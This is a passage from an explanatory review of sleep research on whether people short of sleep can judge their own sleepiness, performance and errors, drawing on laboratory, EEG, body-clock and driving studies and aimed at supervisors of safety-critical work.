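People may also change what they compare themselves with. After a week of short nights, a person may have forgotten what being fully rested feels like and compare today with other recent days instead. A rating of 4 on day 10 would then mean much more sleepiness than a 4 on day 2.

Imagine a clerk who each day becomes half a point sleepier and has one more lapse per test. The clerk rates sleepiness against what has recently felt normal, and each night this "normal" moves halfway towards how that day felt. The rating is 2 plus the difference between today's sleepiness and normal.

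| Day | Sleepiness compared with being fully rested | What feels normal | Rating | Lapses per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.06 | 2.94 | 6 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 2.51 | 2.99 | 9 |
| 14 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 16 |

The clerk's sleepiness rating rises from 2 to 3, with half of the rise on the first day, and then stays at 3 while lapses increase eightfold. Once sleepiness is one point above what the clerk considers normal, both rise by half a point a day, so the difference stops growing. The clerk has answered honestly throughout. If the clerk still remembers being fully rested, a supervisor would do better to ask for a comparison with a day like that.

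The example reproduces the shape of the Pennsylvania ratings but predicts recovery badly. By day 15, the clerk's sense of normal has reached 6.5. If a long sleep removed even half of the clerk's sleepiness, the clerk would feel far better than normal and circle 1, the lowest level on the scale. Banks and colleagues found no drop below baseline after a long night's sleep.

*Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes* found at most a small shift in the reference point. Young men's average KSS rating rose from 3.22 to 4.73 over seven nights of short sleep, then fell to 2.85 on the third day of recovery. The difference between the first and last of these ratings is smaller than the margin of error on either. The average was still 2.92 on the thirteenth day, though a reference point that had shifted in a week should have shifted back by then. Getting used to the laboratory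 would explain the small difference just as well.

The experiment by Banks and colleagues allows another indirect test of whether people judge their sleepiness against the previous day. If they do, four hours of sleep should feel like a relief to someone who has just missed a whole night and miserable to someone who has just spent 12 hours in bed. The two groups' ratings should therefore have differed during the second run of short nights. They didn't differ detectably, though real differences in sleepiness might have cancelled out the effect.

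A reference point could still drift over months or years. *Estimating individual optimal sleep duration and potential sleep debt* measured how far 15 people's usual sleep fell short of their optimal amount. The shortfall had almost no correlation with how sleepy they said they were (0.05), but people with a larger shortfall tended to be worse at staying awake in a test (a correlation of −0.49, just short of statistical significance). This pattern would be expected if people who have slept too little for years regard their condition as normal, but 15 people are too few to rely on.

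### Coarse scales, readiness to fall asleep and boredom

The sleepiness scales are *ordinal*, meaning their levels have an order but the steps between them needn't be equal. On the KSS, for instance, the step from 7 to 8 may be larger than the step from 6 to 7, because 8 is the first level at which staying awake takes effort. A person could get considerably worse within one level and still circle the same number every day.

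A coarse scale can hide a change in one person more easily than in a group. If 13 people all become sleepier, some of them should cross into the next level and raise the average. The scales can also register severe sleepiness, since KSS ratings jump after a sleepless night. Coarseness probably helps to hide the difference between the four-hour and six-hour groups, but it doesn't explain the plateau well.

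People may instead be rating how ready they are to fall asleep, which is what the upper levels of the KSS describe. None of its levels mentions the ability to work, so a nurse kept awake by a busy ward might truthfully circle 5 and still be slow to notice an alarm. But this doesn't explain the plateau, because in the earlier experiment by Carskadon and Dement, people fell asleep faster in daytime tests as the short nights went on. If ratings simply followed readiness to fall asleep, they should have kept rising too.

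Boredom is the weakest of the five explanations. Two weeks in a laboratory taking the same dull test every two hours might make anyone's attention wander, but the eight-hour group took the same tests and its lapses barely increased. Monotony also tends to make people feel sleepier, so it should have raised the ratings along with the lapses.

A more plausible version is that monotony exposes the effects of short sleep. Two people may do equally well in a lively meeting, but only the one who has slept too little drifts off during an hour of watching a screen. If so, the PVT would overstate impairment in varied work. It would still be a fair guide for a signaller or a long-distance driver, whose work is often as monotonous as the test.

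### The case for trusting the ratings

James Horne, who proposed the theory of core sleep, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from much of this research. In *The end of sleep* (2011), he argues that people can adapt to anything from about six to nine hours of sleep without building up a debt or becoming sleepier in the daytime. He also distinguishes sleepiness from "sleepability", the capacity to fall asleep when conditions are right, as people do for pleasure after a big lunch. In a quiet, dim laboratory, conditions are right all day. Some sleepiness also goes away when waking life becomes more eventful. On this view, a moderate rating may be correct, and the laboratory tests may make healthy people look worse than they are.

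The two-week experiment doesn't refute Horne's claim about six to nine hours, because six hours in bed gave participants only about 5.5 hours of sleep. The seven-hour group studied by Belenky and colleagues slept for 6.28 hours and had no significant rise in lapses, which fits his claim. But the researchers thought the group's responses had slowed and then settled at the slower speed, and the group had not recovered after three nights with eight hours in bed. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* reports that lapses kept rising at 6.5 hours in bed, which also counts against it. If those participants slept for about 91% of that time, as the Pennsylvania six-hour group did, they got about 5.9 hours, which is at the lower edge of his range.

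Horne's account is much harder to defend when people sleep less than six hours a night. Sleepability might explain why people fall asleep quickly in a dark room, but not why lapses increase with the amount of sleep lost. Spaeth and colleagues reply that most people on short nights show marked changes that can impair their performance, and that habitual short sleepers also gradually build up a sleep debt.

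The sceptics have better evidence that people notice when they are about to fall asleep. *Falling asleep whilst driving* (Reyner and Horne, 1998) describes an experiment that monitored sleepy people as they drove. All of them knew that they were becoming less alert, and those who fell asleep had fought sleep first. Other researchers had asked drivers about accidents weeks, months or years afterwards and reported less awareness, but by then a driver may well have forgotten the struggle or prefer not to admit it. Reyner and Horne acknowledge that the experiment was extreme, because participants drove for many hours until they fell asleep.

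Sleepiness ratings can serve as an early warning. In *Awareness of sleepiness*, Manousakis, Mann and colleagues kept 18 young adults awake for 40 hours and found that KSS ratings rose about three hours before performance got worse. In *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance*, people short of sleep rated their alertness at 83 on average at their best time of day, when their mean reaction time was 297 milliseconds, and at 29 at their worst, when it was 2,614 milliseconds. Ratings therefore reflect both long hours awake and the body clock. A worker who says they are struggling to stay awake should stop working, whatever the PVT shows.

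Even so, a low sleepiness rating in the second week of short nights is still unreliable, and a supervisor can't use ratings to decide which of two tired workers is more impaired. Dennis, Wohl and colleagues (2017), in *Healthy Adults Display Long-Term Trait-Like Neurobehavioral Resilience and Vulnerability to Sleep Loss*, put 24 adults through short nights twice, on average two and a half years apart. People who felt especially sleepy the first time tended to feel that way again, and those whose performance fell a lot tended to see a large drop again, but the two groups were not consistently the same people.

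## Asking people how well they performed and which errors they made

A supervisor could ask a worker "How well did you do?" or "Which of these did you get wrong?" instead of asking how sleepy the worker feels. Researchers have studied the first question more than the second, and mostly in people who had stayed awake all night.

### Judging the total and judging each answer

Suppose a clerk processes 100 invoices, says "I'm 75% sure" about every one, and gets 75 right. The clerk's calibration is perfect, but the ratings don't help anyone find the 25 mistakes. A second clerk also gets 75 right, and is 60% sure of each of those and 50% sure of each of the others. This clerk underestimates the total but has separated the mistakes from the rest. Sundelin and colleagues call this ability *resolution*, or relative accuracy. A supervisor deciding whether to send a clerk home mainly needs calibration,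 while whoever has to correct the invoices needs resolution.

To measure calibration, researchers often ask for a confidence rating after each answer and then plot the percentage of answers that were right at each level of confidence. Well-calibrated people get about 60% right when they are 60% sure and about 90% right when they are 90% sure. If the curve is flat, people are right equally often however confident they feel.

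### Early experiments with sleepless people

Dorrian et al. (2000), in *The ability to self-monitor performance when fatigued*, kept 18 people aged 19 to 26 awake for 28 hours and tested them every hour on four tasks. Dorrian, Lamond and colleagues (2003), in *The ability to self-monitor performance during a week of simulated night shifts*, noted that people seemed able to track their own decline accurately during a single long period awake, and asked whether this also held over seven night shifts in a row, each from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. According to Sundelin and colleagues, both experiments linked greater alertness to higher ratings of one's own performance. This link could arise because people noticed themselves getting worse, or because they felt tired and assumed they were doing badly.

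Later results were much less consistent. *The impact of sleep loss on performance monitoring and error-monitoring* (Boardman, Porcheret and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28 studies, including four by the psychologist Joseph Baranski and his colleagues. In two of those four, participants rated their confidence after each answer. Sleep loss did not affect their calibration in either study, one of which kept them awake for 46 hours and the other for 28. They were well calibrated at mental addition and perceptual comparison but overconfident about general knowledge, even when rested.

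When researchers asked people to estimate their performance on a whole task, the results depended heavily on the task. In one experiment in the table, from *The ability to self monitor cognitive performance* (2018), Boardman, Bei and colleagues kept 40 adults awake for 60 hours.

| Experiment | Hours awake | Task | Estimate of own performance after the task | Effect of sleep loss on the estimate |
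|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baranski and Pigeau, 1997 | 64 | Perceptual comparison | Accurate at first | Too high after 54 hours |
| Baranski and Pigeau, 1997 | 64 | Mental addition | Accurate | None |
| Baranski and colleagues, 2002 | 40 | Spotting repeated numbers | Too high | Further from the truth |
| Baranski and colleagues, 2002 | 40 | Logical reasoning | Too low | Further from the truth |
| Baranski, 2007 | 28 | General knowledge | Too high | None |
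| *The ability to self monitor cognitive performance* | 60 | Subtracting sevens | Too low | Further from the truth |
| *The ability to self monitor cognitive performance* | 60 | PVT | Accurate | Closer to the truth |

The 2002 experiment had only five participants, so its two rows deserve little weight. Participants overrated themselves at spotting repeated numbers but judged their PVT performance accurately, although both tasks test sustained attention. One possible reason is that the PVT normally shows people each reaction time, whereas someone who misses a repeated number may never find out. Most jobs are more like the repeated-number task, in that people may not learn of their errors.

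In the 2018 experiment, participants' sleepiness predicted how they rated their performance on the PVT at several points, but not how they rated it on the subtraction tasks. On some tasks but not others, people therefore seem to judge their performance partly by how sleepy they feel.

### What the 2021 review found

Eleven of the 28 studies tested whether sleep loss changed how accurately people judged their own performance. Seven found a change on at least one task and seven found no change on at least one, with three studies counted in both groups because they used several tasks. Boardman and colleagues found that people's judgements became more conservative on nine of the 14 tasks where accuracy changed. This made some judgements more accurate but turned some good estimates into underestimates.

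The meta-analysis seems to point the other way. In the seven studies that Boardman and colleagues could pool for this question, people underestimated their performance overall, but somewhat less when short of sleep (p = 0.07). Results varied widely between studies, with an I² (the share of the variation that chance does not explain) of 82%. The rested and sleep-deprived groups clearly differed only on tests of attention. The pool also left out every study in which people overestimated themselves after sleep loss, because the published reports lacked the necessary figures. The reviewers rightly advise caution.

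Even if people really did underestimate their performance less after losing sleep, they would not necessarily be judging it better. Someone who always guesses 70% might score 85% when rested and 75% after a night without sleep. Their error would shrink from 15 points to five because their score fell closer to their guess, even though they hadn't noticed the decline.

Something similar may explain an odd result in a study by Smith and colleagues, which tested 91 people on the PVT, some of them after four hours of sleep the night before. The gap between judged and measured performance was largest in the people short of sleep, but the worst performers judged themselves most accurately. Someone who gives a low rating, whatever the reason, will seem to judge themselves accurately if they also do badly.

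None of the reviewed studies separated people's ability to judge their performance from their general tendency to be confident or modest. A measure used outside sleep research, *meta-d′*, estimates how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones after allowing for this tendency and for how hard the person found the task. The measure would be more useful in sleep research than in most fields because people who have been up all night expect to do badly and may lower all their ratings.

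### A larger experiment

Sundelin and colleagues tested 182 healthy adults, almost twice as many as the largest study in the 2021 review. Everyone spent eight to nine hours in bed at home for three nights. Half then had another normal night, and half stayed awake in the laboratory under supervision. The next day, participants took five short tests on a phone in the morning, after lunch and in the late afternoon, and rated their performance after each one. They had to:

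- touch the screen whenever a letter appeared,
- add pairs of two-digit numbers,
- remember the order in which seven squares lit up,
- recognise words from a list of 12, and
- name the colour in which a word was printed while ignoring its meaning (the Stroop test).

The sleepless group did somewhat worse on most of the tests. In the afternoon, for example, its median was 8.3 correct additions a minute, against 10.1 for the rested group, and its median reaction time was 536 milliseconds, against 491. It also rated itself lower, with 51% of its ratings at or above the overall median, compared with 68% of the rested group's. As a group, then, the sleepless people were right that they had done worse.

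The sleepless participants seem more likely to have rated themselves lower because they expected to do badly in general, or because the tests felt hard, than because they observed how they did on each test. An earlier analysis of the same data found that the sleepless night impaired performance on every test except the Stroop. But participants rated themselves lower on the Stroop too, where 50% of the sleepless group's ratings reached the median, against 65% of the rested group's.

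Sundelin and colleagues then checked whether each person's rating fell on the same side of the median as their performance, counting scores at the median as above it. The sleepless participants were right 55% of the time and the rested participants 59%. The researchers had decided that a gap of at least ten percentage points would matter in practice, and they estimated the probability of such a gap at less than 1%. In case the sleepless had judged themselves by a lower standard, the researchers also compared people only with others in the same group, and the results barely changed.

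A night without sleep may damage people's judgement of their own performance more than these results show. The rested group's judgements were only a little more accurate than a coin toss, so there wasn't much accuracy to lose. Sundelin and colleagues acknowledge that this *floor effect* may have hidden real harm, and the results for the separate tests give some reason to suspect that it did.

| Test | Rested: range for correct placement | Sleepless: range for correct placement |
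|---|---|---|
| Recognising words | 63–73% | 57–67% |
| Order of squares | 62–73% | 54–64% |
| Addition | 51–62% | 52–63% |
| Stroop | 46–57% | 45–56% |
| Simple attention | 44–55% | 41–52% |

The ranges are 90% credible intervals, meaning that the true figure has a 90% probability of lying inside them. On the two memory tests, rested people were clearly better than chance, and sleepless people did noticeably worse than rested people. On the other three tests, rested people were close to chance and sleep loss made little difference. The two memory results are uncertain, and picking them out after seeing all five makes them weaker evidence, but they suggest that sleep loss may do more harm when a person has some useful self-knowledge to begin with.

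The simple attention test was the one most like the PVT, and neither group could judge its own performance on it better than chance. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use self-reports in place of the PVT.

However, the experiment asked participants to guess their rank among 182 people, which is an odd standard because they had no way of knowing how strangers had scored and most of the tests were new to them. A signaller with twenty years' experience might guess that rank badly and still notice that they were slower than last week. The researchers compared different people in the two groups, so they could not test how well individuals recognised a change in themselves, though they would have preferred to. They also suggest that people may do better at familiar work. Even so, they advise that overall judgements like these may be unsuitable for use at work because their accuracy was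 low.

### What a report with 55% accuracy is worth

In a group of 200 sleepless workers, 100 perform above the median. If each worker's report is right 55% of the time, 55 of the better 100 will say they did well, and so will 45 of the other 100. For a supervisor who hears "I did well", the probability that the worker performed above the median therefore rises from 50% to 55%. A rested worker's report would raise it to 59%.

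The calculation assumes that workers are equally likely to err in either direction. This is reasonable here because the sleepless group's ratings split almost evenly around the median.

Each report of "I did well" multiplies the odds that the worker did well by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. Supervisors often start with other information, such as the hours on the roster. If those hours suggest only a 20% chance that a worker is performing well, the report raises it to about 23%. Going from even odds to 90% would take 11 independent reports of "I did well". Asking the same worker 11 times would not work, because the answers would share the same mistaken beliefs.

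"I did badly" is just as weak by this arithmetic, and lowers the probability from 50% to 45%. It should still be taken more seriously, because resting a fit worker usually does less harm than keeping an unfit one at work. Also, nobody in the experiment stood to lose pay by giving a low rating, so someone who admits to doing badly when they could lose a shift for it is probably giving stronger evidence than the volunteers did.

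A person can also do better than the median and still be unfit to work. If everyone on a night crew is short of sleep, half of them are above the crew's median, but all of them may react too slowly to drive a train safely.

### Performance judgements after short nights

Fewer experiments have asked people on short nights how well they performed. In *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity*, 52 young adults slept at home as usual for a week, then about two hours less a night for three nights. They took a 14-minute test in which they had to press a button for every letter except X, and then rated their performance from 1 to 10.

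| | Last test after normal sleep | After one short night | After three short nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for pressing at an X | 49.5 | 52.2 | 53.4 |
| Rating of own performance | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 |

The ratings fell by about half a standard deviation and the errors rose by about a third of one, so these people knew that something was wrong. But nearly all of the fall in their ratings came after the first short night, while the errors rose a little more after that. This resembles the early jump and plateau in sleepiness ratings. If the pattern continued, asking people how well they performed would have much the same problem as asking how sleepy they are. Two tests over three nights are too few to show whether it would continue, and there was no comparison group that kept sleeping normally.

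Four other studies in the 2021 review, including three of driving, compared people's ratings with their measured performance after one night of two to four hours' sleep. Boardman and colleagues note that the ratings moved in the expected direction in all four, even where ratings and performance were not significantly correlated. A correlation measures whether the people who rated themselves lowest also performed worst. If everyone in a group correctly lowered their rating by a point, the ratings still might not show whose performance had declined most.

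Sundelin and colleagues cite a study by Sallinen and colleagues of cumulative sleep restriction during multitasking as evidence that individuals' judgements predict their own impairment poorly. That is a serious limitation for a supervisor choosing which of several tired people to send home.

People who are short of sleep may also be too sure of particular answers. Mathew and colleagues limited 15 men to five hours of sleep a night for five nights and found that they became more confident in their wrong answers on a memory task. Similarly, Lust (2013) found in a dissertation that people limited to four hours of sleep recognised their correct responses as well as ever but were more likely to believe that an error had been correct. A tired worker who double-checks only the answers they doubt would miss more of their mistakes.

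### Signals in the brain after a mistake

Researchers can also use EEG to study how the brain responds to a mistake. A single response can't be distinguished from the brain's other electrical activity, so they average short pieces of the recording taken around each mistake. Chmiel and Nadobnik (2026) explain in *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1* that the resulting waveforms, called *event-related potentials*, show the timing of mental processes to the millisecond.

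Two of these waveforms follow errors. The *error-related negativity* (ERN) is a dip in voltage that peaks about 100 milliseconds after the wrong response. It can appear whether or not the person notices the mistake. The *error positivity* (Pe) is a rise in voltage between about 200 and 400 milliseconds after the response. It is larger when the person notices the mistake, or appears only then.

Experiments in rested people support this division, though not perfectly. In *Error-related negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2020) found no significant difference in the ERN between noticed and unnoticed errors, although theta waves in the same recordings were stronger after noticed ones. In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, Dumsky, Maier and colleagues found that people can become aware of an error without any ERN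 and that awareness is associated with the Pe. The Pe is therefore more useful than the ERN for judging whether a tired person notices mistakes.

Sleep loss tends to weaken both the ERN and the Pe. In the 2021 review, the ERN shrank in six of ten studies and the Pe in five of nine. When Boardman and colleagues pooled seven studies, both reductions were statistically significant (p < 0.0001 for the ERN and p < 0.001 for the Pe). The results were consistent across studies for the Pe (I² = 8%) but much less so for the ERN (71%). Leaving out two studies with unusual methods gave Z-scores of 5.2 for the ERN and 3.01 for the Pe. A Z-score counts how many standard errors the pooled result lies from zero, so these figures are good evidence that the signals shrink but don't measure how much.

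Individual experiments with sleepless people are less consistent. Chmiel and Nadobnik reviewed 82 studies but did not pool the results, because the tasks and methods varied so much. In one experiment, 24 adults had to cancel a response at the last moment. A night without sleep reduced their Pe but left their ERN largely unchanged. In another, with 49 adults, the ERN shrank, while the Pe was larger in the sleepless people who performed poorly. Chmiel and Nadobnik left out studies of partial sleep loss, so their review does not show the effects of weeks of short nights.

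It is also unclear how much a weaker signal matters. *Errors and Action Monitoring*, a review, describes an experiment in which one sleepless night reduced the ERN even on easy trials, where people made no more errors than before. The reviewers think longer sleep loss or worse conditions might have turned this reduction into a visible problem. That is plausible, but a supervisor needs to know whether the person misses the mistake, and researchers in most EEG studies of sleep loss never asked participants whether they had noticed their errors.

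### Signalling errors after one sleepless night or three short ones

In *Awareness of errors is reduced by sleep loss*, Boardman, Cross and colleagues (2024) asked people to report their own errors. They used the Error Awareness Task, in which people respond quickly and can then signal a mistake. In the version described in *Possible Role of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex in Error Awareness*, the names of colours appear one at a time in coloured letters. People press a button if the word matches its colour, but must hold back if it doesn't or if the same word has just appeared. If they press when they should have held back, they press a second key to report the error.

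For example, the person should press the first key when the word "green" appears in green letters, but do nothing if "green" comes up again straight afterwards. If they press out of habit, then hitting the second key shows that they noticed the error, and carrying on without hitting it shows that they missed it.

Boardman and colleagues gave the task to 14 people after one night without sleep and to 27 people after three nights of restricted sleep.

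| | One night without sleep | Three nights of restricted sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 27 |
| Share of errors noticed | No effect | Lower |
| Time taken to notice | – | Longer |
| Pe | No effect | Smaller |

These results are surprising, because one would expect a sleepless night to do at least as much harm as three short ones. Perhaps people who have stayed up all night know they are impaired and watch themselves more closely, while people on short nights feel nearly normal and don't. That would fit the sleepiness ratings for the two kinds of sleep loss, but the experiments did not test it.

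A simpler explanation is that 14 people were too few to reveal an effect. The two conditions also came from separate studies, and an effect that is significant in 27 people but not in 14 is poor evidence that restriction does more harm than deprivation. The restriction result is more convincing on its own than in this comparison, though three nights is short compared with the months of short sleep that many workers get.

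The smaller Pe after restriction may be partly a side effect of people noticing their errors later, so it may not independently confirm that they noticed fewer of them. In their 2021 review, Boardman and colleagues pointed out that if the timing of the Pe varies more from one error to the next, averaging blurs the peaks and makes the signal look smaller, even if it is just as strong each time. They also warned that having to signal errors may make people more attentive to them. If so, workers who aren't asked to report mistakes could miss more of them than the experiment suggests.

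Boardman (2022) concluded in a thesis that people who regularly get some sleep, but not enough, may be unaware of their impaired performance. The evidence on errors doesn't fully support that conclusion, since people can miss particular mistakes and still know that they did badly overall. Evidence from everyday life is weaker still. *The relationship between naturalistic sleep variation* tracked 60 students for a week and found signs of less efficient error monitoring in those who averaged under seven hours a night, but students who sleep less may differ from the others in many ways besides sleep.

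### How missed errors can hide a decline

Even a modest loss of error awareness could distort a worker's judgement of how well they performed overall. Suppose a rested clerk makes ten mistakes a day and notices eight. After several short nights, the clerk makes 15 and notices nine.

| | Rested | After short nights |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes made | 10 | 15 |
| Mistakes noticed | 8 | 9 |
| Mistakes left in the records | 2 | 6 |

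In this example, whose numbers are invented, the clerk remembers nine mistakes instead of eight and reports a slightly worse day than usual, even though three times as many mistakes as usual went uncorrected. A worker who relied on general beliefs about sleep loss would give a better answer here than one who carefully counted the mistakes they had noticed.

Noticing an error also helps people avoid the next one, because they often slow down and respond more carefully afterward. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether sleep loss reduces this adjustment. In one by Hsieh and colleagues, 16 people corrected fewer of their errors, and took longer to correct them, after missing a night's sleep. Their responses were faster and more often right after a corrected error than after an uncorrected one, particularly when they had not slept. Correcting the error may have helped, or they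 may have been more alert when they caught one.

People who are short of sleep usually say they are doing worse when researchers ask them directly. On average they are right, perhaps because they expect to do worse. The popular claim that they don't know they are impaired is therefore too strong. But they can't reliably say how much worse they are doing or which of their answers are wrong. A worker who says "I'm not at my best, but I'd notice if I made a mistake" may well be right about being impaired but wrong about noticing mistakes.

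## How self-assessment varies with the person, the hour, the task and recovery

Group averages hide how much people differ. After Dennis and colleagues limited 24 adults to four hours in bed for five nights, the least affected person averaged about half a lapse or false start per PVT, and the most affected averaged 25. KSS ratings ran from 1.4 to 8.8, nearly the whole scale. A supervisor can't interpret a moderate rating without knowing who gave it.

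### Who is impaired and who feels sleepy

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested whether such differences last. They kept 21 healthy adults awake for 36 hours on three occasions, at least two weeks apart. Participants spent 12 hours in bed a night for a week before two of the sessions, and six hours a night before the other. The researchers used the two well-rested sessions to calculate an *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people. It would have been 1 if everyone had repeated their own score exactly. It was 0.68 for lapses, 0.79 for people's ratings of their own performance and 0.90 for the KSS.

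These differences between people were larger than the effect of the previous week's sleep. Six-hour nights raised KSS ratings in the sleepless session by only about half a point, while the standard deviation between people was 1.9 points. A supervisor who compares two workers' ratings therefore learns more about how they generally respond to sleep loss than about which of them slept less last week. Comparing a rating with the same worker's earlier ones is safer.

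The people who feel worst are not reliably the people who perform worst. Leproult and colleagues (2003), in *Individual differences in subjective and objective alertness during sleep deprivation*, kept eight people awake for 27 hours on two occasions and tested them every hour. Each person's self-rated vigour fell by a similar amount both times (a correlation of 0.95), and so did their reaction speed (0.93), though the researchers had smoothed the data first, which inflates both figures. They found no relationship between the drop in a person's felt alertness and the drop in their performance. This is weak evidence, because with only eight people a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

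Larger samples suggest a weak link. In the experiments by Dennis and colleagues, the rank correlation between KSS ratings and lapses was 0.27 after short nights and 0.29 during total sleep deprivation. *Left Ventricular Ejection Time Measured by Echocardiography Differentiates Neurobehavioral Resilience and Vulnerability* also found 0.29. None of the three correlations is statistically significant, but all are positive and nearly equal. If the true correlation is about 0.28, a supervisor who assumes that whichever of two workers feels sleepier is more impaired will be right about 59% of the time.

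In the Pennsylvania experiment, asking people about their performance would not have worked better. The researchers looked for groups of measures on which the same people came out badly, and found three: the self-ratings, the tests of thinking and memory, and the PVT on its own. People's ratings of their own performance grouped with their ratings of sleepiness, fatigue and mood, not with any of the tests. The statistical method forces the groups to be independent of one another, so it can't prove that feelings and performance are unrelated, but it doesn't determine which group a measure joins.

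Before the experiment, participants filled in two questionnaires about their everyday sleepiness and sleep quality. Their answers accounted for 69% of the differences in how well they thought they had done. That figure is probably too high, since the researchers picked the best predictors from 11 candidates with only 21 participants. Still, it fits Sundelin and colleagues' suggestion that people judge their overall performance largely from general beliefs.

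Past records can partly make up for unreliable self-assessment, because people respond to short nights in much the same way each time. Dennis and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.83 for lapses after short nights, but that describes the average of two rounds. For a single round it works out at about 0.70, or about 0.56 for the change from a person's rested level. A worker who did badly in one round will therefore probably do badly in the next, even if they say they feel fine.

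### The body clock and hours awake

At 4 a.m., most night workers have been awake for a long time, and their body clocks are also promoting sleep. Researchers separate the two effects using *forced desynchrony*, in which participants live in dim light, with no clocks or daylight, on "days" too long or too short for the body clock to follow.

Someone living on 28-hour days gets up four hours later each time, so a 7 a.m. start is followed by one at 11 a.m. Their body clock keeps to its own cycle of about 24.2 hours, so two hours after waking they may be in the middle of their biological day or of their *biological night*, the hours when the body clock promotes sleep. Researchers can then compare tests taken after equal time awake at different points in the body clock's cycle, or at the same point after different lengths of time awake.

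Zhou, Ferguson and colleagues (2012), in *Mismatch between subjective alertness and objective performance under sleep restriction*, put 27 healthy young men on 28-hour days. Thirteen had 9.33 hours in bed per 28-hour day, equivalent to eight hours in a normal day, and 14 had 4.67, equivalent to four. The men took the PVT and rated their alertness on a *visual analogue scale*, by marking a point on a line between two extremes. The researchers measured how far each score had moved from that man's own baseline, in standard deviations.

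Ratings and performance changed by about the same amount in the men who slept enough, but performance changed more than ratings in the men on short sleep. This gap was largest during the biological night, so the men on short sleep underestimated their impairment most during the hours when night workers are on duty.

Some of this gap may come from measuring changes in standard deviations. If a man usually rates himself 80 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, his rating can fall by at most eight standard deviations. If his usual reaction time is 250 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15, slowing to 1,000 milliseconds is a change of 50 standard deviations. Severe impairment will therefore tend to look larger on the PVT than on the rating scale, however well the man knows his own state.

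*Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance*, by Bermudez and colleagues, avoids this problem by comparing how people performed when they gave similar ratings. The study analysed 17 people who lived on days of nearly 43 hours, nine of them short of sleep.

| Rating of own alertness | Mean reaction time with enough sleep | Mean reaction time with short sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth of ratings | 304 ms | 447 ms |
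| Lowest fifth of ratings | 574 ms | 2,592 ms |

People short of sleep were slower at both ends of the rating scale, although a few extremely slow tests probably account for much of the difference. Even in the highest fifth of ratings, 56% of the tests contained at least one lapse, compared with 92% in the lowest fifth.

Felt alertness was still the best single predictor of performance, ahead of the body clock, hours awake and accumulated sleep loss. It was particularly inaccurate when people with a large sleep debt took the test during their biological night, even if they had been awake for only two to ten hours. Bermudez and colleagues point out that night workers are often in this situation and may feel reassured because they have recently slept.

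Other experiments on the body clock suggest that a supervisor on a night shift should ask about sleepiness rather than performance. In *Effects of circadian misalignment on cognition in chronic shift workers*, people felt sleepier when they were awake at the wrong time for their body clocks, but rated their performance about the same. Larger increases in sleepiness went with larger increases in lapses (a correlation of 0.85), while self-rated performance was not significantly related to any test. The p-value of 0.01 with that correlation implies a sample of only about eight people. But *Daily circadian misalignment impairs human cognitive performance task-dependently* also found a clear rise in sleepiness on the first day of misalignment and no significant change in self-rated performance.

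The morning may be the best time to ask people who sleep at night to assess themselves. In the experiment by Belenky and colleagues, the sleepiness ratings of the short-sleep and long-sleep groups differed most in the morning. The three-hour group also had more lapses at 9 a.m. than at 9 p.m., and this difference grew over the week. If a worker felt terrible at breakfast and fine by the evening, the improvement may have come from the body clock rather than from recovery.

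### Driving and other familiar tasks

Self-assessment looks more reliable in research on drivers. Cai, Manousakis and colleagues systematically reviewed studies of drivers' awareness of sleepiness (*I think I'm sleepy, therefore I am*) and found that felt sleepiness did predict impaired driving. Risky driving rises steeply when drivers rate themselves at 8 or 9 on the KSS, where people have to fight sleep.

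In *Stationary gaze entropy predicts lane departure events in sleep-deprived drivers*, nine people drove for up to two hours, once after a normal night and once after a night without sleep.

| | After normal sleep | After no sleep |
|---|---|---|
| KSS rating | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| PVT reaction time before the drive | 225 ms | 280 ms |
| Average length of drive | 120 minutes | 77 minutes |

After the sleepless night, the drivers left their lane at nearly four times their rested rate, and six of the nine ended the drive early. Their reaction times before the drive would not have alarmed anyone who didn't know their rested scores. A KSS rating of 7.6 is a warning even without a rested score for comparison, so the rating was arguably the better warning in this case.

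These results conflict less with the two-week laboratory experiments than they seem to. The nine drivers knew they had missed a whole night of sleep, and people feel that far more strongly than a run of short nights.

Drivers may also find it easier to judge themselves. The car's position in the lane gives them constant feedback, and a rumble strip makes a serious error hard to miss. An experienced driver also has years of well-rested driving to compare with, while most laboratory volunteers have only a few days' experience of the test. Bermudez and colleagues cite Dorrian and colleagues' study of simulated night shifts as evidence that people rate themselves more accurately on tasks that give feedback.

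Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the PVT gives it after every response. In the analysis by Bermudez and colleagues, knowing how much sleep people had lost considerably improved predictions of their PVT performance, even after accounting for how alert they felt. It did not improve predictions for an addition test that gave no feedback, where felt alertness and body-clock time were enough. This suggests that what people fail to notice about accumulated sleep loss depends partly on which abilities the task needs.

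People also have to be awake enough to use feedback when it comes. A driver who nods off for two seconds may not notice the car drifting, which would have warned them. A warning also doesn't restore alertness. In simulator studies, sleepy drivers who hit the rumble strip went on to hit it again.

The wording of the question may matter too. Filling in a rating takes a few seconds, and Bermudez and colleagues suggest that people may judge whether they could manage an equally short task. Almost anyone can rouse themselves for that long. As remedies, they mention having people sit quietly for a minute before answering and asking how well they could stay alert through a ten-minute task. They did not test whether the ten-minute question would improve accuracy. A signaller might be asked, "Could you watch this panel for the next two hours with nothing happening?"

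### Feeling recovered too soon

In the experiment by Belenky and colleagues, the three-hour group's sleepiness ratings returned to baseline after the first of three recovery nights. Their response speed also improved sharply after that night, but then levelled off near that of the five-hour and seven-hour groups. On the third recovery day, they were still slower and had more lapses than at baseline.

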